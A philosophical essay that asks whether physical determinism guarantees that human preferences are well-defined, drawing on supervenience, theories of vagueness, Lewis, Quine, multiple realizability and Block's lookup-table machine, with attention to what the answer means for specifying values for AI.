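# Does physical determinism of behaviour guarantee that values are well-defined?

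## The argument from physics to values

Physical determinism is the thesis that the complete physical state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. People are part of the physical world, so the thesis, if true, covers everything they do, say and choose. Some people infer from this that a person's preferences must be as definite as the person's weight, even if nobody can yet measure them. On this view, "human values" names an object that already exists, and someone building a powerful AI could in principle tell it to find that object and serve it.

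Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person's physical state, the laws of nature and the physical input that reaches the person together fix what the person does.
2. So they fix the person's answer to every preference question, that is, every question of the form "does this person prefer X to Y?", including questions nobody will ever ask.
3. Those answers are the person's values, or at least settle what the values are.
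4. So the person's values are a well-defined object.

Some notation makes premise 2 more exact. Let the answer function A(s, q) give the response of a system in physical state s to the exact physical input q, such as a particular pattern of sound at the ear. The system's policy, π, is the complete rule for what it does after any history of inputs. Anyone who knows A and how each input changes the state can work out π by running the system forward one input at a time. If physics is deterministic, A and π are functions in the mathematical sense, with exactly one output for each input.

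Premises 1 and 2 yield A and π, neither of which is a utility function. A utility function U gives every outcome a number, and it represents a person's preferences if U(X) is greater than U(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. Someone who wants to give an AI a goal usually wants something more like U.

The argument is appealing partly because premise 1 is close to what most scientifically minded people already believe. Rejecting the conclusion can look like assuming a non-physical soul, since if every particle has a definite position, it is hard to see how anything about a person could be indefinite. It is also sound to distinguish "nobody knows" from "there is no fact". Nobody knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, yet there was a number, and a preference question that was never asked looks like the same sort of case.

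The conclusion has practical consequences for AI. If it is true, specifying human values is a measurement problem. The problem may be very hard, but it has a right answer, and better brain scans would bring researchers closer to it. If the conclusion is false, two teams could use the same perfect scan of the same person to build machines that pursue different ends on that person's behalf, without either team getting a fact wrong. *Thoughts on defining human preferences*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that thinking about AI safety may put too much weight on "discovering our preferences" and too little on "creating our preferences". That criticism makes sense only if some preferences would remain to be created after we had discovered all we could.

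### Supervenience and determinism

Supervenience, which is easily confused with determinism, is a relation between two families of properties. M-properties supervene on P-properties when there can be no difference in M without some difference in P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, so those properties supervene on the microphysics of the canvas. Price and authorship do not, because the copy may sell for a different amount and El Greco did not paint it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* adds the converse term: if M supervenes on P, then P determines M. The word "determines" contributes to the confusion, because "the physical determines the mental" sounds like determinism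 but is a different claim.

Determinism connects earlier times with later ones, whereas mental supervenience connects two descriptions of the same moment. Suppose that the physics of the brain involves real chance, and take two people who are alike in every particle. Someone asks both of them, in the same way, whether they would like tea or coffee. Their shared state fixes only that each will say "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3, so one may say tea and the other coffee. Determinism is false here, and so is premise 1 as it stands. But supervenience still holds if the two people were alike in every mental respect, including their preferences, just before they spoke. Determinism could also hold without supervenience, at least in theory, if particles followed deterministic laws while minds varied independently of them.

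According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone accepts some version of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that there cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference. Even dualists who think of the mind as a separate substance accept this. People disagree about whether the laws of nature rule out such a difference or whether it is impossible under any laws. An argument about actual people needs only the weaker version, which relies on the laws of nature.

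A defender can also repair premise 1 for an indeterministic world by letting A(s, q) be a probability distribution over responses. This works, but someone then has to decide how likely a person must be to say "tea" to count as preferring tea. The physical state fixes the probability at, say, 70 per cent, but it doesn't settle whether the threshold is 51 per cent or something higher. The argument has more serious weaknesses than this, so we can grant determinism from here on.

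### Four senses of "well-defined"

The conclusion is harder to pin down than the premises, because "well-defined" can mean at least four things.

- An answer exists. "The largest prime number" fails this test.
- The answer is unique. "The number whose square is 4" fails, since 2 and −2 both qualify.
- There is an answer to every question. The rule "divide 1 by x" gives exactly one result for every other number and none for zero.
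- The answer does not depend on an arbitrary choice by the interpreter. "The numerator of one half" is 1 for someone who writes 1/2 and 2 for someone who writes 2/4. People can agree always to reduce fractions to lowest terms, and then the trouble goes away, but it is their agreement that removes it.

A deterministic answer function passes all four tests if its "questions" are exact physical inputs, but it doesn't follow that values do. One test requires every question to have an answer. Economists usually model preferences as a relation that ranks pairs of options, and Nishimura and Ok (2018) describe the standard case as one in which "we posit that this relation is complete", meaning that it ranks every pair. Economists assume this completeness rather than deriving it from the state of anyone's brain. On arbitrary choice, Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered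 harmful*, granted that an insanely complex utility function could in principle capture a person's preferences. But Sotala objected that there are infinitely many ways to model the same preferences, so someone still has to choose one.

The argument therefore depends heavily on Premise 3. Let F be a rule that turns an answer function into a set of values. For any given F, F(A) is exactly as definite as A, so it is easy to show that values are definite once F is chosen. But for the conclusion to follow, the physical facts or the concept of a value must also single out F, or every reasonable F must give the same result.

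The boldest way to meet this demand is to say that F does nothing, because the answers are the values. Revealed-preference theory in economics is similar in that it identifies what people prefer with what they choose. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects that theory as "completely untenable" and takes preferences to be evaluations, judgements of how the options compare considering everything the person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences likewise treats them as subjective comparative evaluations. Hausman's position is contested (Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma have written against it), but if it is right, an answer is evidence of a preference and can be wrong, much as a thermometer reading can be wrong about the temperature.

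### A device with two states

A very small machine shows how much a complete answer function can differ from a set of wants. It has two internal states, L and R, and responds to two inputs.

| State | Response to "tea or coffee?" | Response to "coffee or tea?" | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | tea | coffee | R |
| R | coffee | tea | L |

In state L the device outputs the drink named first in the question, in state R it outputs the one named second, and every answer flips the state. The device is fully specified. The four responses are its whole answer function, and together with the starting state and the last column they give its policy.

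The table does not settle whether the system prefers tea to coffee. If it is asked "tea or coffee?" repeatedly, its answers alternate, which looks like a taste for variety. If it starts in L and the word order is reversed each time, beginning with "tea or coffee?", it always answers "tea", which looks like a firm preference. Perhaps it wants tea and makes a mistake half the time, but the table treats the two drinks symmetrically, so anything that supports this reading equally supports the same reading with coffee. Or perhaps it cares about word order and is indifferent to the drinks. Most people would say that it wants nothing, and they are probably right, but they would be relying on a view about what a system must be like before it can want something.

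People would more readily ascribe a goal to the robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) than to the device above. It rolls forward, sweeps a camera across the scene and fires a laser at whatever registers as blue. An observer would say that its goal is to eliminate blue. But when a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram, to no effect, and leaves the projector alone. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow things and does not try to remove the lens. Alexander regards redefining the goal to cover these cases ("minimize what looks blue through the current lens, holograms excepted") as fitting a curve to noise. He concludes that the robot is "not maximizing or minimizing anything" but is executing a program, which the essay describes in its first paragraph.

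In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on decision theory, made the case harder by giving the robot a real goal. Dai's robot plans using a model of the world as a flat grid of cells, each with its own intrinsic colour. It predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and its code contains an explicit utility function that counts blue cells as bad. But the world is not a flat grid of coloured cells, so Dai asked what the robot "actually wants". Even an explicit utility function does not yet amount to a preference about the world, because someone has to translate it from the robot's model to the real world.

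Another commenter replied that people differ from such robots because one can simply ask them. A person faced with a puzzle of this kind might admit to being unsure and ask that a wiser version of the same person decide. The rejoinder was to imagine a robot that gives just such a thoughtful speech when questioned and then goes straight back to shooting blue things. Its answer function includes the speech and the shooting alike, and no entry in it marks one as the robot's values and the other as a lapse. (Later writers on AI treat this as the problem of splitting a policy into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, mistakes included.)

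### Actual answers and correct answers

Two LessWrong users had argued over much the same gap in 2009, in the comments on *The utility curve of the human population*, a post about how the value of human lives adds up. The user cousin_it pictured a person's preferences as a graph, with situations as points and preferences as arrows between them, and argued that in any actual human some arrows are missing and others form loops. A utility function allows neither, because it assigns each situation a number. Any two numbers can be compared, so no comparison is missing, and no numbers satisfy U(X) > U(Y) > U(Z) > U(X), so loops are impossible. Turning the graph into a utility function therefore requires changing its arrows, and cousin_it doubted that there was "a single, well-defined, canonical way to perform this surgery".

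For example, suppose someone prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the loop, but each reversal produces a different favourite. Reversing the last gives the ranking sea, mountains, city; reversing the first gives mountains, city, sea; and reversing the middle one gives city, sea, mountains. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a later post on the general problem, considers picking the loop-free ranking that needs the fewest changes, but in this example all three rankings tie. It also considers Hodge decomposition, a technique that gives each option a score by finding the best overall fit to the preferences. If the three preferences are equally strong, all three holidays get the same score, which is a fourth answer. For preferences between gambles, the post concludes that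 neither of its two ways of representing the inconsistency is satisfactory.

Vladimir Nesov replied that one could build an artefact that behaves exactly like a given human and yet works by maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of U. This is true: let U be 1 for any history in which every action follows the human's policy π, and 0 for any other. The same construction works for the tea-and-coffee device or a rock. Nesov conceded that the claim was "both trivial and useless", and cousin_it answered that the aim had been to represent the structure of preferences, which copying behaviour does not do.

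Nesov's better point was to distinguish actual answers from correct ones. An actual answer, A(s, q), is what a person says, or would say, on receiving a given input. A correct answer is right about what the person prefers. People recognise the difference when they notice they have made a mistake, since they do not want their mistaken answer to count as true by definition. Formalising actual answers, including those to questions nobody asks, is "trivial if you start from physics". Nesov described formalising correct answers as a large part of the problem of building a friendly AI, the term then used for an AI that reliably does well by humanity.

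Nesov also thought that no human could comprehend the questions that matter most, which compare entire strategies or histories of the world. He considered a yes-or-no question in English a crude simplification of them. If he was right, premise 2 is also doubtful. The answer function has an entry for every physical input, but no physical input can present such a comparison to a human mind, so the function doesn't cover every preference question.

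Nesov and cousin_it never agreed on whether correct answers exist. According to cousin_it, people can observe only whims, and calling some of them noise requires at least a conceptual way to tell noise from signal. cousin_it asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal Platonic market price that real trading merely contaminates. Nesov declined the comparison, claiming not to understand market prices well enough, and held that noise in the responses does not prove noise in the underlying preference. That is fair, but noisy responses do not prove that an underlying preference exists either. Every sale in a market has a definite price for definite physical reasons, but it does not follow that the goods have one true price.

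The more hopeful of the two disputants also most clearly denied that answers are values. Physics directly yields the answers a person actually gives, but the argument's conclusion is about the correct answers. A defender can still argue that two physically identical people could hardly differ in what they really prefer, so the physical facts must somehow settle the correct answers. This argument relies on supervenience rather than on the answer function. It has to deal with cases like David Lewis's Karl, an imaginary man whose beliefs and desires an interpreter must work out from all the physical facts about him.

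## Why supervenience allows indeterminacy

Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on the day he died, but there may still be no exact answer to whether he was bald. Baldness supervenes on hair, so if two heads match hair for hair, either both are bald or neither is. Yet some heads are borderline cases. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) gives Picasso as a clear case of a bald man and the Count of Monte Cristo as a clear case of a man who is not bald. Varzi adds that neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word specifies an exact number of hairs.

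Preferences can supervene on the physical facts and still be indeterminate. The defender at the end of the last section argued that the physical facts must settle what people really prefer, since physically identical people could hardly differ in what they prefer. But supervenience only requires that such people not differ in their preferences, which can hold even when it is indeterminate what each of them prefers. Baldness supervenes on hair, so the defender's reasoning would also prove that there are no borderline cases of baldness. Two borderline heads with the same hair satisfy supervenience, since neither is balder than the other.

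The example of baldness shows only that a property can supervene on definite facts without being definite itself. A person's mass also supervenes on the particles of the body, and it is about as definite as any property. Preferences might be like mass, but someone who claims this would have to argue from something specific to preferences, because both mass and baldness supervene on definite facts.

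### A set of admissible interpretations

Philosophers use "interpretation" here to mean an assignment of beliefs and desires to a physical system. An interpretation is admissible if it meets every constraint that physics and the concept of preference impose. Let I(s) be the set of all admissible interpretations of a system in physical state s, where s includes whatever part of the system's history matters.

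The notation adapts supervaluationism, a standard treatment of vague words, which Richardson (2023) explains in *Derivative Indeterminacy* using the example of baldness. A vague sentence has many possible precise meanings, and it is determinately true if it is true on all of them. A man with ten hair follicles is determinately bald because he counts as bald wherever the line is reasonably drawn. The corresponding rules for preferences are as follows.

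- A person determinately prefers X to Y if every interpretation in I(s) ranks X above Y.
- A person determinately does not prefer X to Y if no interpretation in I(s) ranks X above Y.
- If some do and some don't, it is indeterminate whether the person prefers X to Y.

(The rules assume that I(s) has at least one member. For a rock it presumably has none.)

Supervenience now means that if s = s′, then I(s) = I(s′), so physical duplicates share the same set. It does not imply full determinacy, which requires all members of I(s) to agree about every preference.

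The holidaymaker prefers sea to mountains, mountains to city, and city to sea. Suppose that the concept of preference rules out such loops and that all three of the smallest repairs are admissible. Then I(s) contains three rankings: sea, mountains, city; mountains, city, sea; and city, sea, mountains. Each of the three original preferences holds in two rankings and fails in the third, so all of them are indeterminate. It is still determinately true that the holidaymaker has a single favourite, because every ranking has one option at the top, but there is no fact about which option it is. An exact physical copy of the holidaymaker would have the same three rankings, and therefore the same indeterminacy.

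As the example suggests, I(s) contains more information than a list of verdicts on separate questions. Williams (2007), in *Metaphysical indeterminacy, Supervenience, and Emergence*, illustrates this with two balls, each of which is in one of two regions, though it is indeterminate which. In one version of the case, the balls are determinately in different regions, and in another they are determinately in the same region. Considering each ball separately reveals no difference between the two versions. Preferences could work the same way. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Ann prefers tea to coffee and whether she prefers cake to fruit, and the same is true of Ben. For Ann, every admissible interpretation that ranks tea above coffee might also rank cake above fruit, while for Ben none does. A questionnaire that marked each preference "yes", "no" or "unsettled" would give the same results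 for both of them.

### Whether a definite base leaves room

Elizabeth Barnes has given an argument that if the physical facts are all determinate, nothing built from them can be indeterminate. As Richardson sets it out, the argument starts with a complete true description of the world at its fundamental level and a description of how things are at some higher level. Either the first entails the second or the two are incompatible. Whatever follows from a determinate truth is itself determinate. So if the fundamental description is determinately true, the higher-level one is either determinately true or determinately false.

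Richardson replies that the fundamental facts can fix the fact that it is indeterminate whether the higher-level description holds. Similarly, it is contingent whether it rains tomorrow because rain and no rain are both possible, and these two possibilities together need not settle whether it will rain. Eva (2018), in *Emerging (In)Determinacy*, constructs a formal model in which a determinate fundamental level coexists with indeterminate higher levels.

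A head with 950 hairs shows where Barnes's first premise goes wrong. The facts about this head entail that it is bald if baldness means having fewer than 1,000 hairs, but that it isn't if baldness means having fewer than 900. On every precise meaning, the number of hairs determines whether the head is bald, but the answer depends on the meaning. If "bald" has no single precise meaning, there is therefore no fact about whether the head is bald. Richardson adds that a coherent account of such indeterminacy does not prove that any exists. It does remove the suspicion that indeterminate preferences would require indeterminate particles.

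### Karl and his duplicate

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, applied this kind of reasoning to a whole mind. Suppose we know everything about Karl as a physical system: his particles, the fields around them, his physical history, and how each of these depends on the others. Lewis calls these facts P. The task is to work out from P what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the facts in P fix these facts about Karl's mind, not how anyone could discover them, and the all-knowing interpreter in the story only dramatises this question.

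That question seems to presuppose that P does fix the rest. Lewis accepts this, but adds that P determines Karl's attitudes only "to the extent that anything does", and that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins". He assumes only that two Karls could not be exactly alike in P and yet differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings. There might be two equally correct ways to resolve some indeterminacy in Karl's mind, but Lewis says that this would not matter, provided that both ways are available for both Karls. The two Karls would still not differ, and in the notation above they would have the same I(s), with more than one member.

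Lewis calls this assumption, which is the defender's own premise about duplicates, a minimal materialism. He points out that the discussion leaves open "whether there is one correct solution or many" and how different two correct solutions could be. He closed the paper by declaring his faith that the constraints on interpretation, once we have found them all, will not permit two perfect but different solutions. If he is right, those constraints rule out indeterminacy, rather than supervenience.

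### Quine's two translators

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that physicalism actually leads to indeterminacy. His argument was about meaning, but it also bears on preferences, because people learn much of what they know about one another's preferences through words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the argument in stages.

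A translator meets people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker assents when there is a rabbit and dissents when there is an owl. Such tests can reveal the sentence's stimulus meaning, which is the set of sensory stimulations that prompt the speaker to assent to it or dissent from it.

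A second translator writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" instead. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every assent and dissent fits this translation equally well. Pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one does not decide between the translations. The question has to use the local expression for "is the same as", which the second translator can take to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" fits both manuals. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed more elaborate objections of this kind, and Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that a translator can always adapt a rival manual to meet them, however unnatural it becomes.

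Quine's second argument concerns whole theories. Suppose two translators both accept theory A, and theory B makes the same observable predictions as A but differs in its claims about what cannot be observed. One translator takes the speaker to believe A, and the other B. Again the speaker's behaviour fits both translation manuals, but this time their translations of what the speaker said can differ in truth value.

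Quine's physicalism rules out the possibility that the speaker means one definite thing that the translators cannot discover. In Quine's view nothing happens in the world "without some redistribution of microphysical states", so either the physical facts fix what a word means or there is no fact about what it means. Quine held that the physical facts do not fix it. Someone who believes in non-physical souls could say that the speaker's soul supplies the missing fact, but a physicalist cannot appeal to anything non-physical.

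Quine and the defender of well-defined values therefore both accept that if there is a fact about what a person means or wants, the physical facts fix it. The defender concludes that physics fixes it because there surely is such a fact, while Quine argues that physics does not fix it and so there is no such fact. The shared premise does not favour either conclusion. Physical reality is definite, in that a rabbit is definitely not the same thing as an undetached rabbit-part, but this does not help the defender because Quine's argument assumes it too, as McGinn observes in *Indeterminacy*.

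The gavagai example looks harmless because a rabbit will satisfy anyone who wants a gavagai, whichever translation manual we use. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses a less exotic case: whether people before Newton meant greater mass or greater weight when they said one thing was "heavier than" another. If one of them asked for the heavier of two stones, one on the Earth and the other on the Moon, the stone with more mass might weigh less. The speaker formed the habit of saying "heavier" where mass and weight go together, and that habit need not favour either stone.

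Many people will object that they know what they mean and want in a way that no translator does. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all raised this objection against Quine. It has some force, but if the mental supervenes on the physical, then so does a person's sense of knowing what they want. Every admissible interpretation already has to account for that sense. This may well shrink I(s), but it doesn't guarantee that only one interpretation will remain.

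### Missing evidence and missing facts

Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had discovered nothing special about translation. Evidence never singles out one theory in any science, Chomsky argued, yet nobody concludes from this that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy.

Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* precisely distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. When two contradictory accounts fit all the same possible evidence, the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. The choice is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one account true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does. Moore uses Quine's physicalism to explain what counts as a fact here. Two accounts are physically equivalent if they are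 compatible with all the same distributions of fundamental physical states. The choice between rival accounts that fit the same evidence is therefore indeterminate if they are physically equivalent and merely underdetermined if they are not.

Suppose two teams disagree about whether a woman prefers tea to coffee. If the answer depends on the state of some neurons that nobody can ever scan, the question is merely underdetermined. If the teams agree about every particle in her body and its history, and both their accounts fit all of it, then the choice between the accounts is indeterminate. Moore stresses that the indeterminacy lies in the choice between rival accounts. The teams may well agree that she prefers either drink to seawater, and that she wouldn't have this preference if her brain were different.

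By this standard, Quine's arguments establish less than he claimed, even if all their premises are granted. To show that there is no fact about what "gavagai" means, Quine needs the rival manuals to be compatible with every physical fact. The story of the two translators shows only that they are compatible with everything the speaker is disposed to say. The speaker's neurons and the causal links between rabbits and the word are also physical, and facts about them may support one manual over the other.

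Quine looked no further than behaviour because everyone learns language by observing what other people say and do. Byrne (2023) replies in *Soames on Quine and Davidson* that people also learn about atoms from observable evidence, but this doesn't mean that the observable facts determine whether atoms exist.

The argument could instead appeal to all the physical facts, but Scott Soames, whose book Byrne is reviewing, found an ambiguity in that version. "The physical facts determine meaning" could mean that they necessitate it, or that someone could deduce it from them by reasoning alone. Nobody has shown that the physical facts fail to necessitate meaning. Meaning probably can't be deduced from them, but this is unremarkable, because "I own a blue car" can't be deduced from fundamental physics either, even when it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point, that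 supervenience can hold with logical necessity even if nobody could know this by reasoning alone. The fact that nobody can see how to infer a preference from a brain scan is therefore poor evidence that the preference doesn't exist.

In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom (1995) concluded that nobody had produced a good argument for or against the indeterminacy of translation, and guessed that the true degree of indeterminacy was not very high. That seems fair. But a defender who claims that physics guarantees definite values needs more than the absence of a proof that they are indefinite.

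### Sharp boundaries that nobody can know

The defender's best reply is to deny that baldness is a counterexample. According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but nobody can know what it is. Timothy Williamson, the theory's leading proponent, writes in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* that borderline cases are "just cases of unavoidable ignorance". According to *Précis of "Vagueness"*, a summary of his book on the subject, the theory's main attraction is that it leaves classical logic intact, including the principle that every statement is true or false.

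Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that an epistemic theory has to explain why anyone should believe that sharp cut-offs exist and why nobody can locate them. Williamson answers the first question partly by arguing that the rival theories have greater drawbacks, and partly by arguing that the way people use a word fixes one correct sharp meaning for it, even though no speaker ever chose a boundary.

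Williamson's answer to the second is that knowledge requires safety from a certain kind of error. Suppose that, as people actually use "bald", the boundary falls at 1,000 hairs. Jack has 998, and someone correctly judges that he is bald. If people had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 997. The speaker would not have noticed the difference and would have said "Jack is bald" just as confidently, but the statement would have been false. On Williamson's view, the speaker was therefore right by luck and did not know that Jack was bald.

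Many philosophers remain unconvinced by the epistemic view. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and suggests that our reluctance to answer doesn't come from ignorance, since knowing all the facts would not remove it. *What makes it a heap?*, another defence of the epistemic view, traces much of this resistance to the assumption that every truth must be accessible from the truths of natural science. Watson, in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, recently defended a version of the view while denying that it is committed to sharp borderlines.

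If Williamson is right and his theory applies to "prefers", the baldness counterexample fails, because a borderline head is either bald or not bald, even though nobody can know which. Likewise, for any person and any two options, it is either true or false that the person prefers the first to the second. This helps the defender substantially, but it follows from a theory of language and logic, and physical determinism contributes nothing to it.

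Classical logic also doesn't guarantee a utility function. It requires each statement about a preference to be true or false, but it doesn't require the true ones to form an ordering. "She prefers tea", "she prefers coffee" and "she is indifferent" could all be definitely false, in which case her ranking definitely has a gap. The holidaymaker's preferences could also definitely form a loop.

The boundary also depends, oddly, on exactly how English speakers use "prefers". Had they used it slightly differently, the word would have stood for a slightly different relation, which we can call preferring*. In a borderline case, Karl might prefer tea to coffee without preferring* it. No interpreter makes an arbitrary choice here, so the theory passes that test for being well-defined. But it is hard to see why someone acting on Karl's behalf should care about the first relation and ignore the second,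 when only an accident of usage that no speaker could detect distinguishes them.

An unknowable boundary also cannot guide us in the cases where we need guidance. On the epistemic theory, there may be an exact probability, perhaps 0.63 or 0.74, above which the person who says "tea" with probability 0.7 counts as preferring tea. Someone told to serve this person's preferences could measure the 0.7 to ten decimal places and still not know which drink to bring. They could at best treat the preference as unknown and hedge, and the theory does not provide the odds for doing so.

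More data would not obviously help a machine find boundaries that people cannot. With a complete physical description of Karl and of everyone who has ever used the word "prefers", it would still need a rule for deriving the number from that description. Wright remarks that we lack "any clear conception of what it would be to locate" these cut-offs. Williamson's explanation appeals to differences in meaning that native speakers are unable to detect, so it may not rule out a machine that could detect them.

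## Multiple realizability and the level of description

Someone with a complete physical description of Karl would still have to find his preferences in it. This would be easy if the preference for tea were identical to one kind of brain state, since we could then scan anyone's brain for that state. In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers held a similar view about pain and other mental states. The best-known objection is multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different things can embody the same mental state.

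Putnam (1975) made the objection using pain in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. If pain is a brain state, there must be some physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells and ended up with almost the same structure. But the brain-state theory is supposed to cover every mental state, so it would be false if octopuses and mammals both get hungry and hunger has a different chemistry in each.

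Putnam proposed instead that mental states are functional states, so a state counts as pain because of how it interacts with inputs, movements and other states. A table can describe these interactions by giving the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of state and sensory input. The table for the tea-and-coffee device is a tiny example, and an engineer could build that device from gears, relays or transistors. Putnam also suggested that any creature able to feel pain must have something like a "preference function" that ranks pain low. A preference for tea would then be whatever state plays the right part in leading its owner to tea, whether it is made of neurons or circuits.

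Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and other sciences. Every payment is a physical event, but some payments involve strings of shell beads, others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical definition of "payment" would have to be "wildly disjunctive", a list of the form "P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ" whose items have nothing interesting in common physically. The list would also have to cover forms of money that nobody has invented yet. Fodor concluded that every individual event a science studies can be physical even if the kinds the science sorts those events into are not physical kinds.

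### Why multiple realizability does not threaten determinacy

A payment by cheque and a payment in beads are both definitely payments, even though they have little in common physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that indefinitely many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and that temperature is something different again in a solid or a vacuum. Yet the gas has one definite temperature. Mathematically, multiple realizability is a many-to-one relation, and a function can be many-to-one. For example, 2 and −2 have the same square, but each has only one square.

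Preferences become indeterminate only if a single physical state s also has several admissible interpretations that disagree. Putnam noticed something similar. One system can embody many different tables at once, so it has a functional organisation only relative to a particular true description of it. (Some philosophers argue that even a rock embodies every table.) This is not a problem for Putnam's theory of pain, which requires only that a creature have at least one description of the right kind. But if one suitable description of Karl has a preference function with tea on top and another has coffee on top, the theory must include a way to choose between them to settle what he prefers. The fact that octopuses and people can both be hungry is not evidence for or against Karl having such conflicting descriptions.

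Multiple realizability prevents anyone from reading preferences off a physical description. Physicists have a bridging rule that gives the temperature of a gas as the average kinetic energy of its molecules multiplied by a constant, but nobody has a comparable rule for preferences. Fodor thought that better access to the brain would not supply one, since even if brains were on the outside, "we wouldn't know what to look for". A long list of the physical forms that a preference for tea can take would not supply one either, because whoever compiled it would already need a way to recognise the preference in each new case. This weakens the hope that better brain scans alone would let us specify values by measurement, since a scan provides the physical state s but not the rule for deriving preferences from it.

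### Kim's objection

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted multiple realizability for the sake of argument. Kim argued that pain can still have a strict physical correlate within each type of structure: one neural state in humans, another in reptiles, and a third in Martians. Kim compared pain in general to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examine a thousand pieces of jade and find them all green, but every piece happens to be jadeite, they have learned nothing about the colour of nephrite. Likewise, if pain in humans and pain in Martians are as different as the two minerals, studying one is no guide to the other. Kinds like these would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a conclusion that supporters of multiple realizability did not want. *Emergence Unscathed*, a reply to Kim, quotes and rejects it.

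Fodor answered in 1997 that only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains. Loewer, in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (2019), calls Fodor's view "immensely implausible" when read as a claim about what the world is like. A more down-to-earth reply is that temperature has different physical bases in different materials, yet physicists still generalise about it successfully. But the philosopher Colin Klein found that few discoveries about brittle steel carry over to brittle glass, which suggests that "brittle" is more like "jade". Preferences could turn out to be like temperature or like brittleness.

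If Kim is right, Karl's preferences could still be determinate, just as a nephrite ring is definitely jade. But findings about human preferences might not apply to Martians or machines. A similar problem could arise within one person, because Kim allows that the neural basis of a mental state may change over time and that several mechanisms may serve the same function at once. Karl's preferences about drinks might then have as little in common with his preferences about careers as nephrite has with jadeite. A utility function puts both kinds of preference on one scale, and anyone using it would have to justify that.

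Some philosophers also doubt that multiple realization is common. In a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, Godman writes that many people think multiple realization protects the scientific standing of preferences, among other things. But Polger and Shapiro argue in the book that the evidence for it is much weaker than most philosophers suppose. They require that two systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and a physical difference alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way.

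Polger and Shapiro apply this test to an experiment in which researchers rewired ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but significantly worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro therefore deny that the function was the same, so they don't count this as one function with two physical bases. Carrie Figdor defends multiple realizability by citing brain-imaging studies in which different areas are active during the same task in different people, or even in one person on different occasions. If Polger and Shapiro are right, human brains may be similar enough for one bridging rule to cover nearly everyone, though someone would still have to find the rule.

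### Three systems with the same behaviour

The examples so far have involved creatures with different internal makeup and roughly similar behaviour. Premise 3 says that a person's answers either are the person's values or at least determine them. A sharper test of this premise requires systems whose behaviour is exactly the same.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one and prints its next line. Block assumed about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more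 than the number of particles in the universe. Nobody could build such a machine, but Block's argument requires only that it be logically possible. He concluded that it would converse as well as Aunt Bertha without being intelligent.

Block extended the idea to a robot that looks up its movements as well as its words. Its table can be finite because sensory signals can be rounded finely enough that behaviour doesn't change, which leaves a finite number of possible inputs in a finite time. Such a table could contain Karl's policy π for the rest of his life. Nesov's expected-utility maximiser could also be built to copy Karl. Karl, the robot and the maximiser would all ask for tea and say that they like the taste.

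Only Karl seems to be telling the truth. The table seems to want nothing. If we take the maximiser's utility function at face value, it wants its history to match π, and it would ask for engine oil if π prescribed that. If the three differ in their values despite behaving identically, then values do not supervene on behaviour alone, and premise 3 fails as stated. Values may still supervene on the complete physical state, because the three are built differently.

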